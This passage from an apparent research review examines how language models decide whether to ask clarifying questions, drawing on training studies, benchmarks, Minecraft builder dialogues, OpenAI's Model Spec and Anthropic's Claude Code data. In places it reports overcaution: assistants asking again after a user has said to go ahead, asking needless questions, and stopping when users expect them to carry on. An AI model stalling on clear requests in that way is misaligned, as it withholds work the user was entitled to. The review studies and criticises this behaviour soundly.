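The fine-tuning made the models better at telling ambiguous turns from clear ones, not just more willing to ask. Otherwise, Qwen would have asked more often on clear turns too. Qwen's d′, which measures how well it told the two apart, rose from 0.3 to 2.9. For comparison, GPT-4o's verdicts on AmbigQA questions had a d′ of 0.55.

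However, the models may have learned PACIFIC's conventions. In one of its conversations, a user asks for the percentage change in stock-based compensation between 2018 and 2019. The table has a row for the total, so the obvious answer is a fall of 2.99%. But the user received that figure two turns earlier, and the correct response in the dataset is to ask which type of compensation the user means. Either response is defensible. Eight passes through similar conversations would teach a model which one the annotators tend to choose, which may be useless with another set of annotators.

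Su and Healey conclude that the main obstacle is answering correctly after clarification, rather than deciding whether to ask. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the 28.4% and 18.0% are shares of all turns on which the model asked a question, including a wrong one. When a question did not match the one in the dataset, the simulated user replied only that it was irrelevant, which left the model little chance of answering correctly.

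The models also got most clear turns wrong. If Llama answered correctly 38.0% of the time after asking the right question, as it did on clear turns, a success rate of 28.4% would mean that about three in four of its questions were the right ones. For Qwen the figure would be about half. Poor questions, rather than difficulty with the replies, could therefore explain the whole gap between ambiguous and clear turns. Su and Healey mention the wrong-question problem but do not report how often the simulated user rejected a question.

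Adding conversation turns written by GPT-4o to the training data helped a little. With one extra turn per conversation, Llama asked on 79% of ambiguous turns instead of 68%, and its success rate after asking rose from 28% to 30%. Nine extra turns raised the success rate to 35% but did not further improve the rate of asking. Varying the share of clarifying turns in the added data from 10% to 90% made little difference. This fits the idea that models need few examples to learn when to ask on this dataset, though it is unclear what they learn.

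### Using disagreement between models as a label

PACIFIC needed people to label the turns. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoided this by using disagreement between models to build its training data in four steps.

1. Five different models answer a request, and the researchers group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy.
2. If the entropy is at least 0.45, the request counts as ambiguous. With natural logarithms, a split of four answers to one has an entropy of 0.50, so a single dissenting model is enough.
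3. A reasoning model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information. When it disagrees with the entropy test, another model decides. This happened for 52% of the training data.
4. For an ambiguous request, a model writes three clarifying questions with simulated replies. The five models then answer again with each reply, and the question that lowers the entropy most goes into the training data.

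Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they call their base model, on about 10,000 such examples. They then used reinforcement learning that compared each of four sampled responses with the group's average. They tested the model on three benchmarks it had not trained on. The table shows how often each version correctly decided whether to ask.

| | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
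| A model that always asks | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| Supervised, entropy labels only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Supervised, reasoning model's labels only | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
| Supervised, both kinds of label | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| Both kinds of label and reinforcement learning | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Supervised on IN3's own training data | 74.4% | 89.8% | 56.0% |

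The two kinds of label worked better together than either did alone on all three benchmarks. Choosing the question by how much it reduced entropy affected what the model asked more than whether it asked. On ClariLM-test, 55% of the model's questions targeted the right missing detail with this step, compared with 43% without it.

IN3 is a weak test of the decision to ask, because 88% of its 108 requests need clarification and always asking beats the full method. CLAMBER is more informative because half of its questions need clarification. The full method gained 10 points there, so some of what the model learned carried over to a dataset built by other people. Training on IN3 transferred to ClariLM-test, with a gain of 13 points, but barely to CLAMBER, with a gain of 1.

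Yang and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method, ClariLM, which uses about 120,000 supervised and preference examples. It scored 81.3%, 89.7% and 64.2% on the three benchmarks, about the same as their own method, which uses a twelfth as much data. This result also fits the latent hypothesis, but the two methods use different kinds of examples, and noisy benchmark labels could limit both methods' scores.

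Their data are also relevant to how post-training narrows a model's answers. The entropy test marked 61% of CLAMBER's questions as ambiguous when they used five models, but 31% when they sampled one model repeatedly. A post-trained model may settle on one reading so consistently that the alternatives appear only in other models' answers.

### Clear requests that look ambiguous

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a surface cue when deciding to ask is to give it clear requests that look ambiguous. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) introduces a dataset with 821 of these, 1,071 ambiguous requests and 2,000 ordinary clear ones. In one of the clear requests that look ambiguous, an assistant has just explained what bots are, and the user asks, "What are their capabilities?" A model that asks for clarification whenever it sees a vague pronoun would do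 so here, although "their" can only mean the bots.

The IBM researchers had a large model write final questions that were meant to be ambiguous, then checked each one by hand. The questions that turned out to be clear from the conversation became the hard examples, and the rest went into the ambiguous group. Because many of the ambiguous and hard examples came from the same source, a model can't rely much on writing style to tell them apart. This is a better control than AmbigQA's rewritten questions, which a probe could detect by length because of their added details.

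The researchers trained a small adapter (a set of extra weights) for Granite 4.0 micro, an IBM model of about 3 billion parameters that had already been through post-training. They then repeated the training without the hard examples.

| Correct decisions | Ambiguous | Ordinary clear | Clear but looks ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 25.0% | 85.0% | 63.3% |
| Trained without the hard examples | 97.1% | 97.5% | 35.4% |
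| Trained on everything | 84.6% | 98.5% | 87.3% |

When trained without the hard examples, the model did extremely well on ambiguous and ordinary clear requests. But it asked about nearly two thirds of the requests that only looked ambiguous, which was worse than before any training. Testing it on only the first two groups would have suggested that it had learned to recognise ambiguity, when it had largely learned a cue. Su and Healey's models and Chen, Sun and colleagues' models were not tested on requests that only look ambiguous.

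The model trained on everything was correct on 92.4% of requests about subjects in its training data. On two subjects absent from that data, it was correct on 92.6% of requests about banking and 90.2% about telecommunications. Prompted models did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was correct on 61.7% of banking requests and 63.4% of telecommunications requests. It did worse mostly because it asked too often about clear requests.

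But He and colleagues generated the new ambiguous and hard examples in the same way as the training data. The change of subject rules out memorised vocabulary, but the model may still rely on patterns specific to one team's way of producing examples. AmbiBench's fine-tuning test had the same limitation. Results on the subjects seen in training suggest that the model may rely on such patterns. Another Granite model with the same training, which could also see retrieved documents, made no mistakes on 196 requests. All 46 ambiguous requests came from people told to refer to something like "the park" without naming it, a pattern that is probably easy to learn.

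### Transfer to requests built in another way

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, researchers taught models to ask clarifying questions over several turns and tested them on a dataset another team had built for a different purpose. Their starting model, Qwen3.5-27B, rarely asked by default. A prompt encouraging it to ask raised the rate to 38.4% when the goal of a request was unclear and 47.2% when details were also missing. The researchers took this to confirm that the ability to ask was in the "pretrained weights" but suppressed.

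Their own results weaken this claim. With the same prompt, the model asked a question in response to 42.8% of complete requests. It had become more likely to ask but could not tell which requests needed a question. Qwen3.5-27B had also been through post-training, so any latent ability could have come from pretraining or post-training.

For the training data, another model, GLM-5.1, wrote several candidate questions at each point in a conversation. GLM-5.1 could see what the user had left out, which the model in training could not. A simulated user replied to each question, and each candidate earned a reward for the details it uncovered and for how complete the final answer was likely to be. The researchers then compared the candidates at each point and trained the model to write them, giving more weight to the better ones:

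weight = exp(advantage / β),

where the advantage is how far the candidate's reward is above the group's average, in standard deviations. With β = 1, a candidate one standard deviation above the average has a weight of 2.7, and one that is one below has a weight of 0.37.

The researchers describe this as offline reinforcement learning, not imitation of GLM-5.1. In practice, the model learns to write questions that a stronger model composed, with extra weight on the useful ones. The weighted method also did only modestly better than ordinary supervised training on the highest-scoring conversations. Supervised training raised the rates of asking to 82.0% and 85.6%, and the weighted method raised them to 88.4% and 91.2%. The rates of asking on complete requests were 6.4% and 5.2%, respectively.

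Training made the model much better at telling these vague requests from complete ones, raising d′ from about zero with the prompt alone to 2.8. The trained model asked for clarification on 88.4% of vague requests and 5.2% of complete ones. But the vague requests had been made by removing verbs and details from complete ones, which left short phrases such as "Help me work on this article" that a model could recognise by their length or generic verbs.

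AmbigQA provides the harder test, because its ambiguous questions are ordinary search queries with no details removed. After training, Qwen asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions and Gemma 3 27B on 34.4%, both up from 1.1%. The researchers call this evidence that asking is a transferable ability. They did not report how often the models asked for clarification on clear questions, but we can estimate it from the F1 scores, which were 26.3% for Qwen and 44.7% for Gemma. If 57.5% of the questions are ambiguous, as in Su and Cardie's sample, the estimated rates are as follows.

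| After training | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions (estimated) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.3% | about 10% | about 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.4% | about 26% | about 0.2 |

The models' readiness to ask transferred to AmbigQA, but little of their ability to tell which requests called for a question did. Label errors in AmbigQA would lower these values of d′, but they could not reduce a value near 3 to one near 0.3. Most of what the models had learned about when to ask seems to have been specific to requests with details removed. Recognizing that a search question fits several events is a different problem, and training on requests with missing details may not teach it.

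None of these transfer tests began with a true base model, so even a clean success could have come from something the model learned in instruction tuning. Zhang, Knox and Choi did begin with base models, but they tested them on the same kind of question they had trained them on. A more useful experiment would give a base model and its tuned version the same clarification training and test both on requests built differently from the training examples. If the base model transferred equally well, the shared skill would have come from pretraining.

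### Whether training improves the use of replies

If training teaches a model only when to ask, it should not improve the model's answers once the user has replied. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* measured how many of the user's requirements the final answer covered, and attributed the gains to information the model obtained by asking. But coverage also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the model hardly ever asked. The gain was about the same on requests with an unclear goal, from 0.49 to 0.64. It was clearly larger, from 0.38 to 0.67, only on requests that also had missing details. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from more thorough answers rather than from the users' replies.

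The trained models also attempted MultiWOZ, in which an assistant has to complete tasks such as bookings. Asking more often did not reliably lead to completing more tasks. Gemma had become more willing than Qwen to ask on AmbigQA, but its MultiWOZ success rate rose only from 15.1% to 17.8%, while Qwen's rose from 11.4% to 24.7%. GPT-5.4 succeeded 39.9% of the time without this training.

The quality of the simulated user also matters when training depends on its replies. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) used multi-turn reinforcement learning to train a model to ask questions during maths problems. Replacing a weaker simulated user with a stronger one raised accuracy from 32.7% to 34.0%, and the model asked slightly more questions. Removing the part of the reward that assessed the model's reasoning lowered accuracy to 27.5%. The model's reasoning with the information it received seems to have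 mattered more than the quality of the user's replies.

Models may need separate training to use the replies to their clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi got their best results by using one model to ask and another to answer. When they merged the two models, scores fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 for Gemma. But on Zhang and Choi's question-answering test, untuned Llama 2 models used replies about as well as their chat versions did, so the ability to combine a short reply with a simple question probably comes from pretraining. Replies in PACIFIC are harder to use because the model may then have to find the right cells in a table and do arithmetic.

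Researchers can train this skill without teaching a model to ask. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to maths problems that had been split into a series of messages, each adding a detail. The user volunteered every detail, so the model did not need to ask. The paper reports that the gains carried over to programming and summarisation, which the training had not covered.

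## When people and current assistants ask

The training studies treated asking a clarifying question as the right response to an ambiguous request. But people often respond in other ways, and a base model learns from what people write. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared people with language models at the same points in the same conversations.

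### Two people building in Minecraft

The conversations come from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, in which pairs of people built structures from coloured blocks in a virtual world. The architect could see the target structure but could not place blocks. The builder placed the blocks without seeing the target, so had good reason to ask questions.

Madge and colleagues combined two earlier sets of annotations for 100 of these conversations. One set marks questions, and the other marks phrases that could refer to more than one thing.

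| What the annotators marked | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmation questions, such as "like that?" | 218 |
| Clarification questions, such as "what color blocks?" | 182 |
| Phrases that could refer to more than one part of the conversation | 24 |
| Phrases that could refer to more than one object | 16 |

Clarification questions made up 182 of the 3,343 utterances in these conversations, or 5.4%, although the paper gives 3.1%, which doesn't match its own total. About three quarters of the conversations contained at least one. Most were about a missing part of the task. When an architect asked for two blocks on either side of a yellow one, "making a t", the builder asked what colour they should be. Other builders asked which way a row should run, or whether to repeat a pattern on the other side.

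Builders hardly ever asked about an ambiguous phrase. Madge and colleagues found only one such phrase that came close to being the subject of a later clarification question. Many of the ambiguities were harmless. For example, an architect who says "that's perfect" is approving the work, whichever part of it "that" refers to.

When an ambiguity did matter, builders tended to guess and then check. One architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder picked a block, the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder corrected the mistake and asked "like that?" The architect could see at once which reading the builder had chosen, and the builder could easily undo a wrong guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that guessing is better than asking under these conditions.

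### What such text could teach a base model

Suppose a base model had learned to continue these conversations exactly as people did. It would ask about none of the 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object, because the builders asked about none of them. On a test that counts questions, it would score the same as a model that could not notice the ambiguity at all. A low rate of asking therefore does not show, by itself, that a base model lacks an ability. (Sixteen phrases are few, and the builders' true rate of asking could be as high as about 17%.)

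The same model would still ask about a missing colour or direction. Text like this could therefore teach a model to ask when an instruction is underspecified and to guess when it is ambiguous.

The Minecraft corpus is far too small to shape a model's habits, but it is useful here as a sample of how people behave when they work together. Other kinds of text would teach other habits. Supporters and teachers in the Grounding Gaps conversations asked for clarification in 3% to 4% of their messages, while encyclopedia articles and quiz sheets hardly ever contain such requests. On question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange, readers can comment on an unclear post to ask for details, so forum text probably contains many more examples. But the person who asks for details is often not the person who answers, so a model could learn from these pages that unclear posts attract questions without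 learning that an answerer should ask them.

### Language models in the builder's place

Madge and colleagues gave language models each conversation up to a marked point and had them write the next message. One person then counted how many of the 16 phrases about objects each model had asked about.

| | Replies containing a question | Ambiguous object phrases asked about (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | not counted | 0 |
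| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, with one worked example | 327 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

If each model replied at all 440 marked points, as the design implies, Llama 2 asked a question 63% of the time and Llama 3.3 87%. The prompt for the builder's role told the model that it "MUST include a question if the instruction is potentially unclear or ambiguous", and the required output format had a slot for one, so neither figure measures how often the models ask by default.

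Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models ask more questions, and more relevant ones. Their best evidence is that Llama 2 asked 10% more questions when told to think step by step. The worked example raised the number further, but it contained a clarifying question that the model may just have copied. The comparison between models is weaker evidence. They count the Llama 3 models as reasoning models, although Meta released them as ordinary instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the set that its developer trained to reason at length before answering, and it asked fewer questions than the much larger Llama 3.3. The smallest Llama 3 model asked about as often as plain Llama 2, so size could explain much of the pattern.

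### Asking again after the user has replied

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten assistants on longer exchanges in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. They collected 1,020 ambiguous or underspecified requests of 12 kinds, such as "Please tell me about the seal" and "Help me write a report". Language models wrote many of them, others came from existing datasets, and two people checked them. The researchers then extended each request into six conversations, each with a different type of simulated user.

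The correct response depends on the type of user. The assistant should now answer if the user is precise and supplies the missing detail, or is refusing and either declines to clarify or tells the assistant to go ahead. The other four types reply vaguely, change the subject, contradict themselves or state something false, and the assistant should ask them again.

Luo and colleagues report that assistants ask too little and that this gets worse as the conversation goes on. GPT-4.1 made the right decision on 78% of opening requests, 57% after one user reply and 56% after two. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 53%, 38% and 22%.

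Much of this decline seems to come from the scoring. The paper also gives each model's score after the user's first reply, split by type of user. For all ten models, multiplying the average of these scores by the score on the opening request gives a number within a point of the lower "second turn" score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the product is 0.534 × 0.712 = 0.380. The second-turn scores therefore appear to count a decision as right only if the previous one was right too, so they would fall even if the model decided as well as before.

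Without that effect, the models do not generally ask less after one reply. When the user replied unhelpfully, six of the ten models asked more often than at the opening request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 75% to 94%, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 87% to 45%. If the scores after two replies are cumulative in the same way, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B asked at only about half of the points they had reached by then, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still asked at about nine in ten. Asking less as the conversation lengthens therefore looks like a weakness of the smaller models.

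The larger models had the opposite fault. When a user refused to say more, the ten models averaged only 44% correct, because they asked again. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked again after 63% of the precise replies. The benchmark assumes that a precise reply settles everything, but some of those questions may have been sensible, since a user who has given the topic of a report may not have given its length. Asking again is harder to defend when the user has just said to go ahead.

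### Reasoning and the readiness to ask

Luo and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models. Their scores for each type of user show why when regrouped by what the benchmark required after the first reply.

| | Asked when it should ask again | Asked when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 45% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 68% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 74% | 41% |
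| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to think step by step | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, told to think step by step | 62% | 24% |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so the difference between them comes from later training. After a reply, R1 asked questions less often than V3, both when a question was wanted and when it wasn't. At the opening request, R1 asked much more often, 85% of the time compared with 65% for V3. Training a model to reason can evidently raise or lower how often it asks questions, depending on the situation.

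A step-by-step prompt made both small models ask more questions, as it had with Llama 2 in the Minecraft conversations. Luo and colleagues call the two models "base LLMs", but both are instruction-tuned. Qwen asked the extra questions mainly of users whose replies called for them, but Llama asked them mainly of users who had already answered or refused to answer, and its overall score fell from 71% to 65%. Thinking step by step seems to bring out a readiness to ask, but not reliably the judgement of when to ask.

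All these rates come from a test that makes the model choose between asking and answering, which may make it ask more often. GPT-4.1 responded with a question to about 78% of Luo and colleagues' opening requests, but it almost never did so when Su and Cardie simply gave it ambiguous search questions.

ClarifyAgent, the framework Luo and colleagues built to improve the decisions, raised both small models to 88% without any training. It has the model track which details are missing and predict which type of user it is talking to before deciding. The models could therefore make better decisions than they did by default, but some of the gain is specific to the benchmark because the framework used the same six user types that determine the right answers.

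### OpenAI's policy on asking

A developer may also want its model to ask few questions. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Unless a mistake would be serious or the task is too ambiguous, the assistant should make an attempt and tell the user what further information would help. Before asking, it should get missing information from context, files or a web search where possible.

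| Request in the Model Spec | Response that OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask what the card should be like |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester |
| Who is on the roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless the user's history shows it |
| Translate code, with an instruction to output only code | Translate without asking where the code will run |

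The Rochester and Giants examples are both ambiguous, and the simple rule from decision theory explains why they are treated differently. "Rochester" more likely means the city in New York, and a user who meant the one in Minnesota can say so in a few words. None of the three professional clubs called the Giants is as clear a favourite, and a full roster of the wrong one is useless. OpenAI treats a San Francisco roster with no supporting context as a violation, which amounts to a rule against guessing silently. By the same reasoning, "Who played Annie?" is closer to the Giants example.

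In the code example, the approved translation begins with a comment naming the assumed environment. Like the Minecraft builders, the assistant acts on one interpretation of the request and makes that interpretation visible.

OpenAI's policy has moved since 2022, when it wrote that ideally its model would ask clarifying questions. Its *Model Release Notes* show the same preference for getting on with the work. In March 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-5.4 Thinking as needing "less back and forth", partly because it can show a plan at the start that the user can correct while the model is still working. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 revision of the Model Spec does not mention clarifying questions, though it does mention small edits without describing them.

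The document is a target that OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow it, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The results cannot show whether models ask clarifying questions when OpenAI wants them to, because the test averages fewer than three conversations per point and does not score them separately for clarifying questions.

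### Assistants and coding agents in 2026

In its guide for developers, OpenAI describes its latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as more likely to ask the user a question when the answer "could materially change the result". It presents this as a consequence of designing a better collaborator, and warns that the model may stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on. According to Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site that summarised the guide, the comparison is with the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the questions don't affect the main result. Kocpc says OpenAI advises telling the model which assumptions it may make on its own, because a blanket instruction not to ask works less well.

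This tendency probably comes from training. Developers who use Astra through OpenAI's programming interface write their own instructions, so ChatGPT's instructions would not explain what they see. This isn't certain, because the Model Spec says that OpenAI may insert messages that developers cannot see. OpenAI also doesn't say which stage of training produced the change, and Astra's pretraining may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

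Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states more explicitly, "We train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks." The post studies Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. Those figures do not appear in the text of Anthropic's post, so Cosmic may have read them off the post's chart.

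Only some of Claude's stops were about what the user meant. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

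The largest group resembles the questions of the Minecraft builders, who also asked mostly about how to carry out a task. Even a clear request can leave a choice between approaches, because several designs would satisfy it.

Claude stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The data can't settle the matter, because nobody checked whether each question was needed. Complex tasks also have more points at which a question could arise, and Claude itself rated the tasks' complexity and the reasons for its stops.

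Anthropic acknowledges that product features might also affect how often Claude asks questions. Claude Code, for example, has a Plan Mode, in which Claude works out a plan before changing any files. If developers turn it on more often for difficult projects, it could produce part of the rise in questions with complexity even if the model's own tendency to ask stayed the same. The users in the study were also overwhelmingly working on software, where a wrong guess often shows up when the program runs.

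Claude Code's built-in instructions could also affect how often it asks questions, since a prompt alone made Qwen3.5-27B ask far more often on VagueBench. To find out how much of Claude Code's behaviour comes from training, Anthropic could turn Plan Mode off and run the same model on the same tasks with and without those instructions. People could then judge which questions were needed.
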